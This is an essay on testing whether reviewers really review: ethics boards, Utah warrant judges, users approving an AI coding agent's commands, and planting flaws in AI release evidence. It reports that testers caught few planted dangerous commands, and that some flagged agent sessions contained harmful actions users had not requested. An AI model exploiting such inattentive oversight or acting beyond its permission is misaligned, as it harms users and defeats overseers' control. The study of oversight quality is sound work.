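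Dueber also insisted that the gel was safe. The doctor who led Coast's review was a gynecologist who knew the gel's main ingredient, propylene glycol, and had seen surgeons use a similar product. Coast hired toxicologists, who found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose, but they wrote their report the day before the hearing, about five months after the approval. Even if the gel had been harmless, Coast would still have approved it without the evidence it was supposed to require.

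The FDA's witness, Joanne Less, pointed out that a real study of such a risky device would also have needed the FDA's approval, so Coast's mistake alone shouldn't have put patients in danger. That is true if the company is honest, but one prepared to invent an FDA clearance might not have asked for that approval.

Dueber had a better point when he asked why GAO had tested only three boards and not 40 or 50. One failure out of three is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 91 percent among similar boards, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. GAO also didn't choose the three at random. It looked for independent boards with light paperwork requirements, and such boards may be more careless than most. Kutz told the committee that he couldn't say whether the failures were isolated cases or the tip of the iceberg. The test is strong evidence about Coast but nearly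 useless for estimating how many boards would have made the same mistake.

GAO also set up a fictitious review board, with a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. It registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services and advertised fast approvals. A real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery, and a research coordinator said the attraction was the low price and quick turnaround. Coast had advertised similarly, with a coupon for a free first review worth $1,300 and an invitation to "coast through your next study". An approval rate close to 100 percent could be a selling point in such a market, and customers who want a demanding review would have little reason to choose a board like Coast.

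### One fake protocol against 356 real ones

A record like the one Markey described would have been a good reason for GAO to test Coast, though Coast's approval rate was not what led GAO to do so. The record could not have replaced the test, because how strongly a run of approvals suggests a rubber stamp depends on what share of protocols are unfit, which nobody knew. A good board might refuse 90 percent of unfit protocols and never refuse a fit one. If one protocol in a thousand is unfit, 356 straight approvals are only 1.4 times as likely from a rubber stamp as from that board. If one in a hundred is unfit, they are about 25 times as likely.

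The fake protocol avoided this problem because GAO had designed it without real evidence of safety. The good board would have approved it 10 percent of the time, so Coast's approval favored the rubber-stamp explanation by 10 to 1, whatever the base rate among real protocols. The minutes and the email showed how Coast had reached its decision, which made the approval much harder to dismiss as one unlucky miss.

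Coast IRB (2009) promised comprehensive reforms within days of the hearing. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* quotes a statement in which Coast admitted that it had been "mistaken" to think its members' credentials were enough protection. The FDA found that Coast had failed to determine whether the study minimized the risks to participants, or whether those risks were reasonable given the likely benefits (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). Several large customers left, and by the end of April Coast had announced that it would close, which affected about 300 ongoing studies. The FDA had inspected Coast four times before the test. The first three inspections found only minor problems, and the fourth led to a warning letter about Coast's misuse of expedited review.

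### How little anyone measures

Fourteen years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies responsible for about 2,300 American boards had still not assessed how well board review protects people. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year between 2010 and 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections carried out about seven inspections a year. Both agencies checked whether boards followed the regulations. The problems that most often led to formal FDA letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Good minutes help auditors, but a board can keep them and still make a bad decision, as Coast's own minutes showed.

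The boards don't measure their effectiveness either. GAO interviewed 11 organizations that run boards, and nine collected performance data, mostly on the number of reviews, turnaround times, customer satisfaction and compliance. Only one surveyed research participants. Some experts and officials told GAO that none of the available measures directly examined whether boards made ethical decisions or protected participants. Better measures are hard to develop because a participant's safety also depends on the researchers, the sponsor and the hospital. If nobody is harmed in a study, the board may have prevented harm, or the study may already have been safe.

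Some experts suggested giving boards mock protocols to see whether they identified the key ethical problems, much as Goldman and Katz had done four decades earlier. This would now be easier to organize, because testing the boards of two companies, WCG and Advarra, would cover about 44 percent of investigational drug research. Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of this research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012, and the two companies handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share.

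GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services bring experts together to examine ways of measuring whether boards protect people, and adopt them where appropriate. Experts discussed the options at public meetings the department held in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although the department had not adopted any new measures.

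## Deliberation time and differences between reviewers

Many review boards record turnaround time, but this can include weeks in a queue before anyone reads the study. Records of when a reviewer opened the file are much rarer. Utah has kept them for search warrants since March 2017. Police officers there apply through an electronic system that logs, to the second, when the officer submits an affidavit (the sworn statement supporting the request), when a judge first opens it, and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to analyze 33,465 reviews by 119 judges up to January 2020, and is the largest quantitative study of warrants so far.

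The proceedings are *ex parte*, as at the FISA court. The judge must decide whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable person would think that a crime had probably occurred and that the search would turn up evidence of it.

### Five approval rates from one set of records

The approval rate in Utah is anywhere from 90 to 98 percent, depending on how one treats withdrawals and second attempts.

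| What the rate covers | Approved |
|---|---|
| First submissions, with withdrawals in the total | 89.90% |
| All decisions, including those on resubmissions | 93.14% |
| First submissions, without withdrawals | 93.56% |
| Final outcomes, with withdrawals in the total | 96.96% |
| Final outcomes, without withdrawals | 98.14% |

The study's headline approval rates are 93.14 percent on first submission and 98.14 percent eventually. Its tables show that 93.14 percent is the rate for all decisions and that the first-submission rate is 93.56 percent, a difference too small to matter.

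What happened to the applications that failed at first matters more. Of every 100 first submissions, judges denied about six and officers withdrew about four. Officers later got approval for seven of those ten. Officers submitted one application seventeen times. A judge's first refusal caught a real gap if the officer added missing evidence before trying again, but it achieved little if the officer only reworded the request or found a more lenient judge.

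Some of the withdrawals may also be cases where a judge caught a problem. The paper describes them as applications that officers took back before a judge could review them, but the typical withdrawal came six and a half minutes after a judge had opened the affidavit. Some of these officers had presumably heard that the judge wasn't satisfied.

### Three minutes or twelve?

Half of all reviews took 3 minutes 3 seconds or less. For an approval, that time includes producing the warrant itself.

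| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least | Mean without 17 extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 | 9:03 |

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In theory denials should be faster, because a judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing but has to find all of them before approving. The authors suspect that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A judge who refuses must also write the officer a reason, which takes time. If writing doesn't account for the whole gap, judges slowed down when they saw a problem, which is mild evidence that their review is substantive.

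Utah's courts dispute the findings. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes the state judiciary as saying that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the authors had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. According to the judiciary's own data, judges average about 12 minutes per warrant.

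A 12-minute average is compatible with a three-minute median, as when nine warrants take three minutes each and a tenth stays open for 93 minutes. Utah's review times are similarly skewed. The mean of all 33,465 was 22 minutes 45 seconds, but it drops to 9 minutes 3 seconds without the 17 longest, which each lasted more than 60 hours. One denial that stayed open for 126 days added more than five minutes to the mean. The judiciary's 12-minute average lies between these two means, so a different cutoff for extreme cases could produce it from the same records.

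State figures for the year starting in April 2017, which was part of the study period, were skewed in the same way. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* reports that judges took about eight minutes on average to approve each of nearly 9,400 warrants, but approved almost 60 percent of them in less than three.

The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the statement that KSL NewsRadio quoted didn't identify the errors. One possible cause is a software fault that some judges had described to the authors, in which the system logged them out in the middle of a review. If logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short. The authors looked for signs of this and found none, but they admitted that their version of the data probably wouldn't show it.

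Such a fault would have to be very common to change the median much. Three minutes is also close to what observers measured before Utah's software existed. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, Richard Van Duizend and others sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

### Whether judges had time to read

To find out whether judges could have read what they signed, the study compared how long each approval took with the time needed to read the affidavit at 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. A judge who took less time than the fastest of these speeds requires couldn't have finished reading even at that speed. These speeds are generous, since adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute on average, and 600 is typical of people scanning a text for particular words. The study concluded that judges skimmed or only partly read at least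 half of the affidavits they approved.

The median approved affidavit has 979 words. Reading it would take about 4 minutes 7 seconds at the average adult speed, 2 minutes 48 seconds at 350 words a minute, and 1 minute 30 seconds at 650. To read every word and approve it in the median time of 2 minutes 50 seconds, a judge would have to read much faster than most people and then decide at once.

But a judge may not need to read every word. Each affidavit contains standard language, about 188 words in the general form, and a passage on the officer's experience. When the researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts of the case, the median length fell to 465 words. An average reader can read that in under two minutes, which leaves almost a minute of the median approval time to think about it. The claim that judges didn't properly read half of the affidavits therefore depends a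 lot on what they were supposed to read. A judge can probably skip the officer's credentials without harm, but not the list of places and things to be searched, because the Constitution requires a warrant to describe them specifically.

The evidence is much stronger for the fastest approvals. Excluding resubmissions and warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less. The affidavits for these warrants were no shorter than usual, with a median of 1,008 words, and the median approval took 43 seconds. Reading an affidavit of that length in that time would require a speed of 1,400 words a minute. Reading only the facts would still require about 600 words a minute.

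### Whether longer affidavits took longer

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take more time. But the correlation between length and approval time was only 0.069, which means differences in length account for about half a percent of the variation in time. Measuring only the length of the facts gives a correlation of 0.066. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that such a weak correlation suggests a perfunctory reading.

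The low correlation between an affidavit's length and its approval time is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation. Some approvals in the data stayed open for many hours, in one case for 43. If a judge opens an affidavit, gets called away and approves it hours later, the recorded time has nothing to do with the affidavit's length. Enough of these cases can hide a real relationship.

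Longer affidavits did take longer to review in an analysis that controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background, the district and the date. Each additional word added about a tenth of a second, so 600 more words added about a minute. Median review times, which are much less sensitive to extreme cases than correlations are, also rise with length. The table covers affidavits that mention only one type of crime.

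| Type of crime | Approved warrants | Median length in words | Median approval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 |
| Drugs | 31 | 852 | 2:08 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 |
| Violence | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 |
| Other | 2,754 | 1,403 | 3:25 |
| Vice and morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 |

According to the paper, the times for the more serious categories did not keep up with the word counts, but ranking the categories by time gives almost the same order as ranking them by length. Judges may have taken longer because some crimes are more complicated, rather than because there was more to read. Either way, they seem to have responded to the material in each case. Still, 600 extra words for each extra minute is scanning speed, so judges most likely skimmed, and did so for longer when there was more text.

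### Good reasons to be quick

Judges have offered several explanations for fast approvals. Todd Shaughnessy, a Utah district judge, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that officers sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits for the same crime scene, with only a sentence or two changed. He goes straight to the new information instead of rereading every line. He also thought judges could properly read a simple request for a drunk-driving blood test in under 30 seconds. An officer may also have phoned the judge beforehand to discuss the case, which the timestamps wouldn't show.

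de Figueiredo and colleagues checked what they could. The median approval time for drunk-driving warrants was 1 minute 58 seconds. Without them, the median for the rest rises from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmissions, where a judge may need to check only the part that was wrong, adds three seconds.

To test whether repeated affidavits explained the short review times, they measured how much text each affidavit shared with every other and removed any that was at least 90 percent similar to another. The median review time for the rest was 2 minutes 38 seconds, slightly shorter than before. None of these had a near-copy among the approved affidavits, so having just read one can't explain the judges' speed. Shaughnessy's explanation is surely right for some warrants, but it doesn't account for the overall speed.

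The authors could not measure phone calls. They understood from judges that conversations with officers before a decision were relatively rare and that judges seldom handed affidavits to their clerks.

A short review can be sound if staff have prepared the case. At the FISA court, an attorney analyzes each application first, so timing only the judge would miss most of the work. Utah's judges mostly had no such help. In some districts prosecutors commonly check affidavits before officers submit them, but prosecutors are on the same side as the police.

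### What the fast approvals let through

Michael Drechsel, a Utah court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the real question was whether judges were approving warrants without probable cause. He said the courts hadn't seen this happen and would act quickly if they did. That is the right question, but not seeing mistakes is weak evidence that there are none when hardly anyone looks for them. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 percent. James Blanch, another Utah judge, told the Tribune that he had seen two challenges to a warrant's probable cause in six years. If the police search someone's home and find nothing, there is usually no trial at which that person could object.

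Steven Burton, a defense lawyer, said that if a judge approves a sound affidavit without reading it carefully, the decision is right only by coincidence. Such a sign-off is not substantive, even though the decision is correct.

The authors read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. As they expected, most were justified, but several had very weak grounds for probable cause. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat and asked to take DNA from two suspects without explaining in the affidavit what the DNA was for. In another, an officer had good evidence that someone at an address was sharing child sexual abuse material, but asked to search everyone who lived there. The judge's review time for that warrant is unknown because it dates from 2013, before the system recorded when judges opened affidavits. More often, the faults were minor, such as a missing address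 or confusing grammar.

The authors then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which officers could enter without knocking. The affidavit had nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Other affidavits asked for broad access to phones without enough facts to support it, and one request for a search warrant should clearly have been for an arrest warrant.

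The most striking of the 40 took 39 seconds. An officer wanted to search a phone for evidence of drug offenses, but the form listed "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises to be searched. The affidavit gave a name further down. The judge apparently accepted the text the software had carried over from the officer's form, so the warrant named nobody. Its literal wording allowed the police to seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake was probably harmless, because the officer knew whose phone it was. But anyone who had read the warrant before signing it would have noticed, and software that both presents the request and drafts the decision makes it easy to sign without reading.

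These examples show that judges approved bad warrants, but not that fast reviews let more of them through than slow ones did. The researchers knew when they read the warrants that judges had approved each of the 40 within a minute, and they didn't compare the number of faults with that in slower approvals. They described the problems as consistent with those in the larger sample.

The study also didn't report how many of the 231 warrants lacked probable cause, which would be more useful to know than all the timestamps. If five did, or about 2 percent, judges would have approved roughly 650 unfit applications in all. They denied 2,195, so if every denial was correct, they caught about 77 percent of unfit applications. If 23 of the warrants lacked probable cause, the catch rate would be about 43 percent. These rates would mean very different things for how well Utah's judges protect people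 from bad searches, but the same approval times are compatible with both.

Even that calculation assumes that the denials were correct, which nobody can check. The agency that runs the system told the authors that it deletes applications 21 days after officers submit them, and the courts said they didn't keep applications that judges denied or officers withdrew. The authors could therefore read only approved applications, so they couldn't tell whether judges had stopped subtle faults or only obvious ones, or how often they had denied a sound request. There is also no established standard for how long a review should take or what share of applications deserves approval. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, acknowledged this but still found the authors' reasons for concern persuasive.

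### What a clock can measure

The time between opening a file and deciding is an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading it in that sitting. A very short time can therefore rule out a full reading, unless the reviewer already knew the material. But the interval can also include time spent on other things, as it did for the judge whose denial took 126 days, so a long one doesn't establish that anyone read the file.

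A quick approval can be strong evidence of poor review when the application has an obvious fault. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor after breaking down her door. According to press reports cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge had signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each. That is only a little faster than Utah's median approval. The law requires specific grounds for a no-knock entry, such as danger to the officers or a risk that someone will destroy evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues say the affidavit contained little or no evidence of either. A careful reader could have noticed this, so the approval time is relevant. It would be much less relevant if the fault were a false statement that nothing in the affidavit revealed.

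Review time also becomes a worse measure once reviewers know that someone is using it. The authors advise against requiring judges to spend a minimum time on each warrant. Officers would wait longer, but judges could leave the page open and read no more than before. Utah's existing timestamps are more trustworthy than timestamps recorded under a required minimum would be, because judges had no reason to manipulate them. The authors report that judges were shocked to hear that any reviews took less than a minute.

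### When judges disagree

Comparing judges partly makes up for the lack of a standard, because if two judges treat the same applications differently, they can't both be right, whatever the correct approval rate is. Within the same Utah district, some judges approved nearly 100 percent of applications and others less than 80 percent. About twenty judges had a median approval time of two minutes or less, including a few with medians of around a minute. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

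Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 applications, and one approves 99 while the other approves 80. They must disagree about at least 19 applications. One of them is wrong in each disagreement, so together they make at least 19 mistakes, but the approval rates don't show which judge made them.

Most judges deny at least 4 or 5 percent of applications, so those who approve everything may plausibly be treating review as a formality. But a strict judge may also be asking for more than the law requires. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave figures ranging from 10 to 90 percent for how certain one must be to have probable cause. With standards that far apart, two judges could both read every application in full and still have very different approval rates.

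The comparison also depends on judges getting similar applications. In Utah, judges take turns on call for a week, two weeks or a month, depending on the district. Over several years, judges in the same district should see a similar mix, but court administrators told the researchers that assignment was far from random, and senior judges may be able to choose easier shifts. Police officers also admitted holding back requests until a judge they preferred came on duty.

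Choosing judges this way probably makes them look more alike than they are. If officers save their weakest requests for a lenient judge, the strict judge sees stronger ones and approves more of them, while the lenient judge approves the weak ones anyway. The difference in approval rates understates the difference in how they would treat the same request. Easier shifts for some judges could instead make judges look more different than they are.

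The denial rates for individual judges are also uncertain. Utah hadn't kept the denied applications, so de Figueiredo and colleagues used shift patterns to infer which judge had probably denied each one. They couldn't do this for two of the eight districts and left them out. They also left out judges with very few decisions, but some of the remaining judges may have had only slightly more than 30. A judge who denies 7 percent of applications in the long run has an 11 percent chance of approving 30 in a row, so a 100 percent approval rate over 30 decisions means little. Over 280 decisions, about the average number per judge, the chance is practically zero.

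Judges' backgrounds were also related to their decisions, though not always as the authors had expected. Former prosecutors had about 30 percent lower odds of approving a warrant than other judges. Former defense lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster than their colleagues. Each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval. The authors caution that these findings don't show what caused the differences. Experienced judges may be faster because they have learned where to look, or because they no longer look closely.

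The paper takes the variation as a sign that the average judge is not a rubber stamp, since judges who signed everything would all have the same approval rate. That is a fair inference about the group, but any particular judge could still be a rubber stamp, and the denials could be mistaken. A cleaner comparison would give several judges the same affidavit, as Goldman and Katz did when they sent the same study protocols to several ethics boards.

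## Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Goldman and Katz, and later GAO, tested ethics boards with protocols they knew were flawed. Any organization can test its own reviewers in a similar way by planting errors in their ordinary work. It prepares items that fail the standard, mixes them with real ones without warning the reviewers, and records how many of the planted items they stop. The share they stop is a direct estimate of their catch rate.

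A good test also includes items known to be sound. A reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error, and only their objections to the sound items would show that they weren't telling sound items from flawed ones.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and changes files on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent and announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

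Even the 97 percent figure excludes actions that users had stopped reviewing. By June, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

To test whether the approvals reflected real review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

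The testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

People also added little to the automated check. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that it let through, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. If a company asked people to review only the commands that the check had passed, they might therefore catch well under 13.6 percent.

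A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven is close to a rubber stamp, but people at work may behave differently from these testers. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own files were at risk would presumably look harder. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted command was clearly dangerous, too, so the testers would probably have caught even fewer subtle ones.

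Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result describes the group, not any individual. One tester in seven may read every prompt, or all of them may read about one prompt in seven. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster and may have made up a larger share of those who reached 50 prompts.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish, since the results support a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. Even so, Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI tools, agreed with the announcement that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he still wanted more independent confirmation of the company's other safety claims. Anthropic recommends that people continue to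 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

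### What the refusals mean

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more than permission prompts. They probably read the plans, since someone who hadn't read one would have little reason to reject it. But a user might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, or because they realized from reading it that they had asked for the wrong thing. Users with strong views about what they want built can still miss a step that would delete their backups.

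Planting flaws in some plans could show whether users reject plans because they notice problems or because they would prefer something different. If users rejected 39 percent of ordinary plans and 42 percent of plans with a dangerous step, nearly all of their rejections would reflect preference. If they instead rejected 95 percent of the dangerous plans, they would clearly be noticing the danger.

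The testers' catch rate also allows a rough calculation of how many ordinary permission prompts could be unfit. If users never refuse a sound prompt, the base rate is the rejection rate divided by the catch rate:

*b* = *R* / *s* = 0.03 / 0.136 ≈ 0.22

Up to 22 percent of prompts could therefore be unfit to approve, with users approving most of them. The true figure is probably far lower, because Anthropic believes most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and users surely refuse some of those out of personal preference. If they refuse 2 percent of sound prompts, the estimate drops to about 9 percent, and if they refuse 3 percent, it drops to zero. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and users catch 13.6 percent of those, only about one refusal in 220 would stop anything dangerous, and the 3 percent rejection rate would be almost useless as a measure of safety.

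The calculation also assumes that users catch unfit commands at the same rate as the testers. If developers working on their own code catch half of them, at most 6 percent of prompts can be unfit. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, whereas an ordinary unfit command might affect only slightly more than the user intended. If users catch fewer than 13.6 percent of these subtler commands, the share of unfit prompts could be above 22 percent.

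### Why rare faults are easier to miss

A high approval rate may itself lower the catch rate. When nearly everything a reviewer sees is sound, the reviewer gets used to approving and becomes more likely to miss the rare error.

Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than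 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Experts doing their real jobs also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. The cases were spread over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1 percent of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, when half the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

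The radiologists knew during the second reading that they were in an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But people probably try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting for the result, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the radiologists did worse in the clinic.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people mainly want more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Rarity didn't reliably reduce their ability to tell targets from harmless items. In a reviewer, the shift towards wanting more evidence would lower both *s* and *f*. The average shift was large, and professionals were no more resistant to it than novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, though,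 so publication bias may have inflated the average.

If the effect carries over to courts and committees, careful applicants may be making their reviewers less alert. An agency that drops its weak requests sends the court fewer unfit ones, but a judge who rarely sees an unfit request would be more likely to approve it.

It is uncertain how far the effect carries over, because reading a warrant application is quite different from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. They also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline items as belonging to it. Judges and executives seldom learn which of their approvals were mistakes, so rarity might affect them less than it affects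 people in a laboratory, or might even make them stricter.

Repetition can also dull attention. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Its experiment can't separate fatigue from the effect of rarity, because testers who saw the dangerous command late had also seen more harmless ones first. The distinction matters for a committee that approves one AI model a month. Its members won't be tired of clicking, but they may still expect every model to be fit for release.

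### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports use planted errors to measure screeners' performance and keep them alert. A system called threat image projection adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to some scans of real passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The US Transportation Security Administration said in *Threat Image Projection* that the images keep officers "focused and attentive" and that it used the results to evaluate officers and plan their training.

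The best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners find real items comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items, with the odds of passing a covert test almost 50 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in score. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a 90 percent score on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real bombs.

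The evidence that planted images make screeners more alert is weaker. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners found a larger share of the banned items in a set of bags where such items were common, and kept up the improvement in the next set, where the items were rare again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the projection system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the same is true in the United States.

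Becker and colleagues also ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. Adding extra images with known targets helped every time. In the last experiment, students found 74.4 percent of the rare targets with the extra images and 68.7 percent without them. Most of the gain was for the letter that the researchers planted most often. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could have been chance. An airport that planted mostly guns might therefore make its screeners better at finding guns but not much better at finding explosives.

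Planted errors can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader who also saw many planted targets would do better than two readers who saw none, the arrangement used by an Australian breast screening service. Their volunteers looked for letters or for blobs resembling tumors. With planted targets, they found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. For a sign-off on something dangerous, more false alarms might be acceptable, since an unnecessary question usually does much less harm than a missed fault.

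### Planting flaws in the evidence for a release

An AI developer can't directly copy the airports' method, because screeners see bags constantly, while a developer's leadership may consider only a dozen models a year. Inventing an entire fake model would take enormous effort, the executives would probably recognize it at once, and the test would yield only one observation.

But each deployment sign-off relies on many pieces of evidence, and an organizer outside the release team can plant flaws in those. The organizer could change a number in a summary so that it no longer matches the test results, attach results from an earlier version of the model, or remove the only test that supports one step of the safety case. Planting four such flaws in each of five decisions would give the developer 20 observations.

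The main danger is that a planted flaw might influence the real decision. To prevent this, the organizer should keep a sealed list of the flaws together with the correct documents. The reviewers write down their objections and a provisional verdict. The organizer then discloses every planted flaw, including those that nobody noticed, and restores the correct documents. The reviewers decide again on the real evidence, and only this second decision takes effect. In their mammogram study, Evans and colleagues similarly kept the planted cases out of the official records, and if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, they revealed that it was part of the study.

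The organizer should also decide beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who points out that the results come from the wrong model has caught the flaw, but one who asks for "more detail on testing" probably hasn't.

Different flaws test different abilities. A reviewer can spot a contradiction between two documents by reading both closely. But if the organizer deletes a failed test from the summary and leaves it in the raw logs, only someone who opens the logs can find it. Reviewers without access to the logs will almost always miss it, as FISA judges miss well-hidden omissions. That result would still be useful, because it would show that the reviewers need access to the logs rather than a reminder to concentrate.

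### How many planted flaws are enough

If reviewers catch all ten planted flaws, we can say with 95 percent confidence that their catch rate is at least 74 percent (the tenth root of 0.05). The table gives this lower bound for several results, including two where reviewers missed one flaw.

| Planted flaws | Caught | Catch rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
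| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

A test with ten or twenty planted flaws can show that a committee catches most flaws of the kind tested, but not that it catches nearly all. Small tests can also expose poor reviewers. If a committee catches none of ten flaws, its catch rate is at most 26 percent at the same confidence level.

The bounds assume that each flaw is an independent test. Reviewers who find one flaw may start looking for others, so 20 flaws in one file would be much weaker evidence of the catch rate than four in each of five files.

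Comparing individual reviewers takes far more data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener had to see before at least 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. About 100 were enough while the average score was below 90 percent. By the end of the four years, average scores had risen and screeners differed less, so it took 189. A developer needs far fewer planted flaws to check whether its committee works, but ten are too few to judge which of two executives is more careful.

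### Deception, cost and unrealistic errors

Reviewers may resent being tricked, and executives may come to distrust the company's safety staff. But reviewers can agree to the testing in advance without knowing when it will happen. All the radiologists in the mammogram study had given written consent, and none reported recognizing a planted case. ICO's *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on people who check AI decisions, suggests that organizations consider "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to make sure the reviewers' input is meaningful.

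More worryingly, reviewers might start to assume every fault is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. Similarly, an executive who saw a strange test result might think the organizer had planted it and would remove it later. Reviewers should therefore have to report everything suspicious, and somebody should investigate every report that doesn't match an entry on the sealed list.

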